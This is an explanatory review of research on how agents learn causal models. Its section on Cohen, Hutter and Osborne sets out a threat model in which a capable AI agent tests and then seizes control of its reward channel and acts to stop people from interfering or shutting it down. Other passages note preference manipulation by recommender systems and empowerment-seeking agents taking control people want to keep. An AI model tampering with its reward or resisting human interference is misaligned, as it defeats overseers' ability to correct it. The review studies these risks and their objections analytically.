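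The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal. It permits influence when the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would judge the result at least as good as being left alone. A tutor might pass this test with a willing student. Bob's natural self objects to any conspiracy content, so only inaction passes in his case.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics cannot show which answer is correct. The same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. If the content were treatment for an addiction, for example, many people would trust the later self who approved of it. Their argument is about values and does not measure how often deployed systems change people's preferences. They draw analogies between the table and current methods, likening recommender systems that maximise clicks to the first row and training on raters' judgements of finished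 answers to the second, since flattery or hidden information can win the rater over before the judgement. These analogies depend on simplifications. They do not conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people often help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

### Testing where the reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable agent would also experiment on the process that delivers its reward. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

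Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. Two models fit everything the agent has seen: the reward is either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, these numbers are equal, and more observations don't change the agent's relative confidence in the two models.

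The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. If the reward is 1, the first model is wrong. The agent will get this result because the developers connected the reward to the camera. The experiment is sound and gives the agent a true belief about what causes its reward, but an agent that acts on this belief has no further reason to improve the world.

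Cohen's argument has these premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It does not start out regarding the "box" model as far more plausible than the "camera" model.
4. A test costs little compared with what the agent could gain from it.
5. The agent is able to secure control over what the camera sees.

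A simple calculation combines the second, third and fourth. Let p be the agent's probability for the camera model, and N the number of further rewards it expects. If the camera model is true and nobody removes the paper, the agent gains 0.4 each time, so a test is worthwhile if p × 0.4 × N is greater than what the agent loses by testing. With p = 1% and N = 1,000, the expected gain is 4. With p = one in a billion and N = 5, it is practically zero.

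Much of the argument rests on the third premise, whose truth depends on the agent's situation. Cohen thinks it fails for a program that only plays chess, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game, and no chess move would distinguish the two. The premise is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers. The fifth premise determines how dangerous the result would be. An agent that could only hold up a piece of paper would do little harm, because somebody would take the paper away. Cohen worries about an agent that could prevent this, since under the camera model it would gain by stopping anyone from ever interfering.

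His interviewers object that developers could cover the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they need some signal for this, such as a button. The camera model then becomes "the number that reaches the camera, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data. This model is a little more complicated, and he thinks it is worth investigating whether developers could make it so complicated that the agent never takes it seriously. The interviewers also object that the agent might find it easier to alter its own memory than to control its surroundings. Cohen answers that an agent that only altered its memory would still expect people to shut it down the next day.

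A deeper objection is that an agent could understand exactly where its reward comes from without wanting the reward. One critic compares such an agent to a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because taking it would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that his argument doesn't depend on an agent's ultimate motives, because an agent that does well across many unfamiliar games has to find out what earns reward in each and then pursue it.

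The critics answer that a player who dislikes cheating would do equally well. Such a player aims for the score it would have received without cheating, which equals the actual score in every honest game. The two kinds of player behave differently only when cheating could raise the score. Good results in ordinary training therefore cannot show which kind of player the training has produced, just as the agent cannot use its own records to distinguish the box from the camera. Cohen's argument is strong for an agent that selects its actions to maximise the reward it predicts, but the premises alone do not establish that training will produce such an agent.

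Developers could also try to make one of the premises false. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches, including agents that consider only the immediate future, agents that imitate people and agents that avoid risk, and explain their concerns about them. An agent that considers only its next reward gains at most p × 0.4 from the test, so even a small loss of reward would deter it. But it would be of little use for long tasks, and as the clickbait example shows, it could still influence people in ways that bring immediate reward. Cohen has designed an agent for which the second premise fails, and he thinks this is why it could be safe. He expects the premise to hold for agents produced by ordinary progress in reinforcement learning, unless developers deliberately try to make it false.

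## Whether agents learn to experiment

Cohen's agent thinks of a test, carries it out and draws the right conclusion from the result. Training does not automatically produce this ability. An agent that tries actions at random will often eventually learn what they cause, but one that experiments on purpose chooses the most informative trials and uses the results in its later decisions.

### How many experiments a causal graph needs

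Randomising a variable shows what it affects, but the random choice replaces the variable's usual causes, so the experiment can't show what they are. One experiment is therefore seldom enough to find every arrow in a causal graph. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number needed.

Suppose gene B affects genes A and C, and A also affects C. An investigator who knows none of this first randomises the activity of A. C varies with A, so A must affect C. B does not vary with A, but A and B are correlated among cells with the same level of C. Independent causes of a shared effect produce this pattern, so B must also affect C. She still can't tell whether B affects A, because randomising A would have hidden any such effect. She then randomises B and sees A respond. Together, the two experiments identify one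 of the 25 possible causal graphs of three variables.

An investigator who randomises one variable at a time needs at most N − 1 experiments to work out the causal graph of N variables, if N is greater than 2. In the worst case, when an arrow connects every pair of variables, she needs all N − 1, even if she uses each result to choose the next experiment.

Randomising several variables at once, independently, is much faster. If she randomises only one variable of a pair, she learns whether it affects the other. If she randomises neither, she learns whether an arrow connects them but not always which way it points, and if she randomises both, she learns nothing about that pair. With eight variables, she can number them from 000 to 111 and run one experiment for each of the three digits, randomising the variables that have a 1 in that place. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so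 for every pair some experiment randomises exactly one of them. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so she cannot learn from them what affects it, and she needs a fourth round in which she only observes.

In general, she needs log₂ N + 1 experiments in the worst case, rounded down to a whole number. If she can randomise at most k variables at a time, and k is less than half of N, the worst-case number is (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k.

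| Variables | One at a time | At most eight at a time | Any number at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 63 | 19 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 319 | 11 |

These counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, and that the variables don't affect which cases the experimenter sees. They also assume that each experiment is large enough to show exactly which variables are independent. Each experiment counted is a whole randomised trial, so an agent that sets a variable once and observes the result has completed only a small part of one.

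### Rewarding an agent for finding its own mistakes

Ordinary reward depends on an agent's results, not on the information it gathers. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) instead proposes rewarding an agent for creating situations that could expose errors in a causal model. The paper gives the example of someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise and uses it to predict the sunrise. That person will discover the mistake only by going somewhere without roosters.

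Their program first learns to predict each feature of the next moment as a weighted sum of the current features, and it draws an arrow wherever a weight is large. If an arrow means that a high value of feature i leads to a high value of feature j, the agent earns reward for producing a high i together with a low j. If it succeeds, the arrow may be spurious. The program then refits the model with the new records included, works out a new reward and repeats the cycle.

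The correct graph, in their definition, is

G* = argmin_G max_π L_π(G)

where L_π(G) is the average squared error of graph G's predictions on data from policy π. In other words, the correct graph is the one that does best under the policy that is worst for it.

Random actions are enough if some graph predicts everything perfectly, because they eventually include anything another policy would do. They can fail if every graph makes some errors. Suppose a light predicts a reward with 99% accuracy everywhere, while a sound predicts it perfectly except in a distant room. To reach the room, the agent has to choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row, which happens about once in 1,000 random attempts. In the records of these random attempts, the light is wrong 1% of the time and the sound 0.1%, so a program that can use only one clue will pick the sound. But if an agent heads straight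 for the room, the sound fails every time and the light is still right 99% of the time, so the definition favours the light.

Volodin and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where a player collects food and uses keys to open chests. They report that it produced better causal models than random actions or an agent trained on the game's own reward. However, they wrote the features by hand and judged success by the causal graph, not by how well the agent played. The definition also has a gap, since a correlation due to a hidden common cause will pass the test if no policy can disturb it.

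An agent can also receive reward for having control over its surroundings. A common measure of control is empowerment, the largest amount of information that the agent's action can carry about the situation s′ that follows:

empowerment = max_P(a) [H(s′) − H(s′ | a)]

H is uncertainty in bits, as before, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. An agent with four buttons that each light a different lamp has an empowerment of 2 bits, because anyone who saw the lamps could tell which button it had pressed. If someone cuts the wires and the lamps flash at random, its empowerment is zero, however varied the flashing is. The agent sets the action itself, so empowerment depends on what its actions cause, not on which lamps tend to flash together.

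A reward for empowerment encourages an agent to look for actions with dependable effects. It gives the agent no reason to learn about anything it cannot influence, such as what causes the tides. It may also lead the agent to take control of things that people would prefer to control themselves.

### Learning to intervene from reward alone

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent would learn to experiment without any special reward for doing so. They used a policy-gradient method to train a neural network with memory on a very large number of short episodes, each with a different causal graph. The network's design included nothing specific to causation. They then fixed the network's weights and tested it on new graphs, so it could learn about each one only through its memory of the current episode.

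Each graph had five variables, one of which was always hidden and could act as a confounder. The value of a variable was the sum of its direct causes, each multiplied by 1 or −1, plus a little noise. In each of the first four steps, the agent could set a visible variable to 5 and see what happened to the others. In the fifth step, which Dasgupta and colleagues call the quiz, the environment set a randomly chosen visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then picked a visible variable and received its value as reward. Of the 59,049 possible graphs, 408 were held out for testing. These included every relabelled version of each test graph, so the agent had never trained on an equivalent graph.

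An agent that knows only correlations can choose badly in the quiz. Suppose A is hidden, the environment sets B to −5, and the other variables follow these rules:

| Variable | Rule (plus noise) | Average if B happened to be −5 | Average if someone sets B to −5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (hidden) | None | −2.5 | 0 |
| B | A | −5 | −5 |
| C | −A − E | 5 | 0 |
| D | A − B | 2.5 | 5 |
| E | A | −2.5 | 0 |

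If B were low without being set, A would probably be low too, and C would be high. But setting B has no effect on A. An agent that relies on correlations will pick C and earn nothing on average, while one that knows the causal effects will pick D and earn 5.

An agent that picks at random in the quiz earns −1.25 on average, and one that only avoids the variable set to −5 earns about 0. Agents that learned action values without any memory of the episode did no better than these two strategies. One that ignored its input scored −1.247, and one that used its current input scored 0.080.

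Some of the trained agents could not intervene. One of these could ask for cases in which a variable of its choice happened to be 5, which is still observational data. Dasgupta and colleagues compared it with a program that had the exact value of every correlation in the graph but used nothing else. The agent earned significantly more reward (p = 0.00006), and its advantage came entirely from cases where the variable in the quiz had a direct cause. This pattern is expected from causal reasoning, because setting a variable that has no causes gives the same result as observing it.

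Agents that could intervene did only slightly better overall than the agent that asked for observations (p = 0.06). They did clearly better when a hidden confounder affected the variable in the quiz (p = 0.00001), where observations are generally not enough. They also did significantly better than agents whose interventions were random. In a workshop paper on the same experiments, *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2019) describe the intervening agent's performance as close to optimal.

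The workshop paper also points out a shortcut. If the agent sets B to 5 and the quiz later sets B to −5, the quiz values are the earlier ones with their signs reversed, apart from noise. An agent could therefore set each of the four visible variables once, remember the results, and pick whichever variable was lowest when it set the one in the quiz. Four random interventions include all four variables only 9% of the time and miss the one in the quiz 32% of the time, so much of the agent's advantage over random interventions may come from never testing the same variable twice. This is a sensible way to experiment, and the agent learned it from reward alone, but it doesn't require working out a causal graph.

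The shortcut would not help the agent that could only ask for observations. If that agent reversed the signs of what it saw, it would make the same predictions as the program that used correlations, but it did better than that program. Its result is therefore better evidence of causal reasoning than the higher scores of the intervening agents.

In another version, the agent had to pick the variable that would have been highest in the previous step if the environment had set a different variable. Agents trained on this hindsight task earned more reward than the ordinary intervening agents, but only when the noise in that step determined which of several otherwise equally good variables was highest. The agents' ranking stayed the same in graphs with six variables.

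All of these tasks set aside time for experiments. The first four steps offered no reward, so the agent gave up no reward by testing. An agent at work usually has to notice for itself that it lacks causal knowledge, and then decide whether a test is worth the reward it would lose.

### Whether a fixed data set is enough

Dasgupta and colleagues' agents acted on their environment throughout training, whereas a large language model gets most of its training by predicting a fixed collection of text. A contributor to the online discussion *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* objects that this may be the wrong task to scale up, because a model that only predicts learns P(x | y) but needs P(x | do(a)) when it interacts with people.

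The online essay *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* contains one version of the objection, which holds that a larger and more varied data set would not solve the problem. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) The argument assumes that the data leave out some common causes, that the model simply fits the data as closely as possible, and that people later use it to make decisions. The model's actions then create situations in which the old correlations no longer hold. The argument concerns changes in P(y | x) from one place to another, and the example is again shorts, ice cream and unrecorded sunshine.

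With the figures from the original ice-cream example, suppose that a cloudy city has sun on 10% of days and a sunny city on 90%. Among people in shorts, 50% buy ice cream in the cloudy city and 79% in the sunny one. A model trained on equal numbers of people from both cities, without being told which city each record comes from, will predict a 74% chance of buying ice cream for everyone in shorts. That is too high for the cloudy city and too low for the sunny one, and more records from the same two cities will not correct it.

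Labelling the records by city would correct these predictions but would not reveal the causal effect. In the cloudy city, 50% of people in shorts buy ice cream and 21% of other people do, even though wearing shorts does not affect whether anyone buys it. If shorts alone determined how likely people were to buy ice cream, the same percentage of people in shorts would buy it in both cities. The percentages are 50% and 79%, so something else must vary between the cities, but the labels do not identify it.

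Defenders of training on text reply that, besides records of clothes and purchases, text includes descriptions of the weather, explanations of why things happen and the results of experiments. A model that reads the report of a randomised trial can learn the effect of a drug without giving it to anybody. People also learn most of their science this way, and very few have tested for themselves whether smoking causes cancer. A model might also infer a hidden cause from clues in the text, for instance by recognising that a passage comes from a travel guide to a sunny city.

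Sceptics answer that people bring some experience to their reading. Children drop and push things and test their parents' limits long before they read about causes, although this teaches them more about physical objects than about statistics. Sceptics also doubt that a model that can explain confounding will allow for it in its own decisions. A related worry is self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as the choice of someone who knew more. Further training on the model's own interactions might help, but it is unclear how much is needed. If that training also only fits a fixed set of records, the model may replace its old misleading correlations with new ones.

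The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The limit on observational data applies to records in which nobody set the variables and nobody described their causes. A large collection of text is not such a record, so the limit does not prevent a model from learning causal effects that people have already established. But a model cannot learn from reading about an effect that nobody has tested and that does not follow from what is known. It would have to experiment, and it may be able to learn how to do so from a fixed data set.

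### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues compare this possibility to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments. They trained a network by behavioural cloning of an expert and then let it act. During training, the network never saw the results of its own actions.

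Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert intervened on each variable in order, starting from a random one, to see its effects. The environment then specified a variable to maximise. The expert used what it had found to choose the best intervention, and the reward was the value of the specified variable.

The researchers trained the network only on graphs in which D does not affect E, even indirectly. D and E could still be correlated in the training data through a common cause. An imitator that memorised which variables affect which would therefore learn that changing D never raises E. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes running through D. The network also could not simply apply what it had learned about other pairs of variables, because each variable had its own fixed place in the input and its own actions.

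The imitator earned close to the best possible reward on these graphs. Because simple rules can also earn a good deal, Lampinen and colleagues checked whether it was following one of four:

| Rule | How it chooses an action |
| --- | --- |
| Highest value | Repeats the intervention after which the named variable was highest |
| Largest change | Repeats the intervention that changed the named variable most, in the opposite direction if the variable fell |
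| Correlation | Uses the correlation between each variable and the named one |
| Adjusted correlation | Does the same after controlling for all other variables |

The imitator's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. The "largest change" rule is a reasonable way to use an experiment, so beating it is more impressive than beating the correlations.

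A second experiment used ten variables, but only five mattered in any one episode, and a cue identified those five for the agent. The expert tested only those, and the training data left out some sets of five. When the imitator met one of the missing sets, it quickly learned to test each relevant variable once and ignore the rest. The cue made the task easier than most real research, where the hardest part is often finding out which variables might matter.

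These results are consistent with the limit on observational data. The training records included interventions, made by the expert rather than the learner. The imitator learned an experimental procedure from these records. At test time, it used that procedure, changing D to find its effect on E, which the records did not contain. When it could only observe the new graph, it could not make up for the missing intervention.

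The expert based each decision on results that the imitator could also see, so the imitator avoided the usual danger of copying someone better informed. An expert that already knew the graph would have skipped the tests, and its imitator would have learned to skip them too. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues in which behavioural cloning did poorly at a causal learning task and a Decision Transformer did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore.

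Explanations in words helped imitators learn causal strategies in a more complex environment with images, even when two features always occurred together in the training data. If every correct object is both red and round, for example, an imitator needs an explanation such as "this one is correct because it is red" to learn from the records which feature matters. This supports the defenders' point that text can supply information missing from the other records.

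Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. When its prompt contained a few examples of experiments, with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the same kind of strategy to new cases. Because the prompt included these examples, the result does not show that the model would have experimented without them. Chinchilla dates from 2022, so its mistakes are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

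### What good decisions imply about causal knowledge

The experiments described so far concern how an agent might acquire causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however it was trained.

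The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples include setting a variable to a constant, adding 2 to it, or swapping "yes" and "no". The agent must also handle random choices among such interventions. It knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain afterwards. Its regret δ is the gap between its expected utility and the highest possible.

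The theorem applies to almost all decision tasks that meet two conditions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that its utility depends on, and the best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment. If the agent always chooses optimally, its choices across all the changes determine the arrows and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects its utility. "Almost all" excludes cases where the numbers happen to cancel, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

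The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet without being able to see it, and earns 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. When the sprinkler is on, the lawn is wet with a probability w that we want to discover. We tell the agent that we will switch the sprinkler on, but that with probability q we will instead dry the lawn by hand. The lawn will then be wet with probability (1 − q) × w. An optimal agent bets on "wet" when this is above one half and on "dry" when it is below. If it changes its bet at q = 0.375, then

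w = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

We can do the same with the sprinkler off, making the lawn wet by hand with probability q. If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.286, the lawn is wet 30% of the time without the sprinkler. The difference between 80% and 30% shows that the sprinkler affects the lawn, and since the graph has no loops, the lawn cannot affect the sprinkler. If we then leave the sprinkler to its usual causes, we can work out from the agent's switching point how often the sprinkler normally runs, which completes the causal model using only bets on a single variable.

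We can recover a nearly correct model from a nearly optimal agent. If the agent's regret is never more than 0.05, it may bet the wrong way when the chance of a wet lawn is between 47.5% and 52.5%, so it could switch anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406. Our estimate of w would then lie between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret bound δ. Weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also used the method to reconstruct causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

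They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. An agent that learned such a model for one purpose could therefore use it for others.

The theorem limits what agents can learn from some fixed data sets. Suppose an agent learns to predict a label from some features, and its records contain only features and labels. As with the clothes and purchases, such records generally cannot show which causes which. But if the agent could handle every change to either, its decisions would reveal which causes which. So no training method can guarantee good decisions after every change unless the records contain more information or the agent starts with assumptions that settle the causal direction. This supports the sceptics about such records, but it does not apply to text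 that states the causes.

The theorem applies only to an agent that does well after every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe. No existing agent is known to do this. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. An agent that always works in the same conditions may need no causal knowledge.

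One can also object that the conclusion is close to the assumption, because an agent must already know something about an intervention's effects to say what someone should do after it. Richens and Everitt reply that one would expect the agent's decisions to reveal only how its utility responds, not the causal relations between hidden variables several steps away. The less obvious part of the result is that decisions reveal those relations too. The bets on the lawn, for example, also reveal how often the sprinkler runs.

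Another limitation is that the theorem shows the agent has learned a model only in the sense that an outsider who could question it about enough changes could reconstruct the causal graph from its answers. The agent need not store anything that resembles a graph, or be able to answer a direct question about causes. The theorem also doesn't show how the agent got its knowledge, which could have come from experiments, from reading or from a programmer.

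The condition that the decision must not affect the environment excludes most reinforcement learning agents, which earn reward by changing their surroundings. Richens and Everitt think the condition mainly simplifies the proof. The survey *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on agents that learn causal models "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that general agents, like robust ones, must contain a model of their world. A model that predicts the results of an agent's own actions may still omit causal relations between things the agent never changes. For example, an agent could know which button lights which lamp without knowing whether the heat from one lamp makes another fail.
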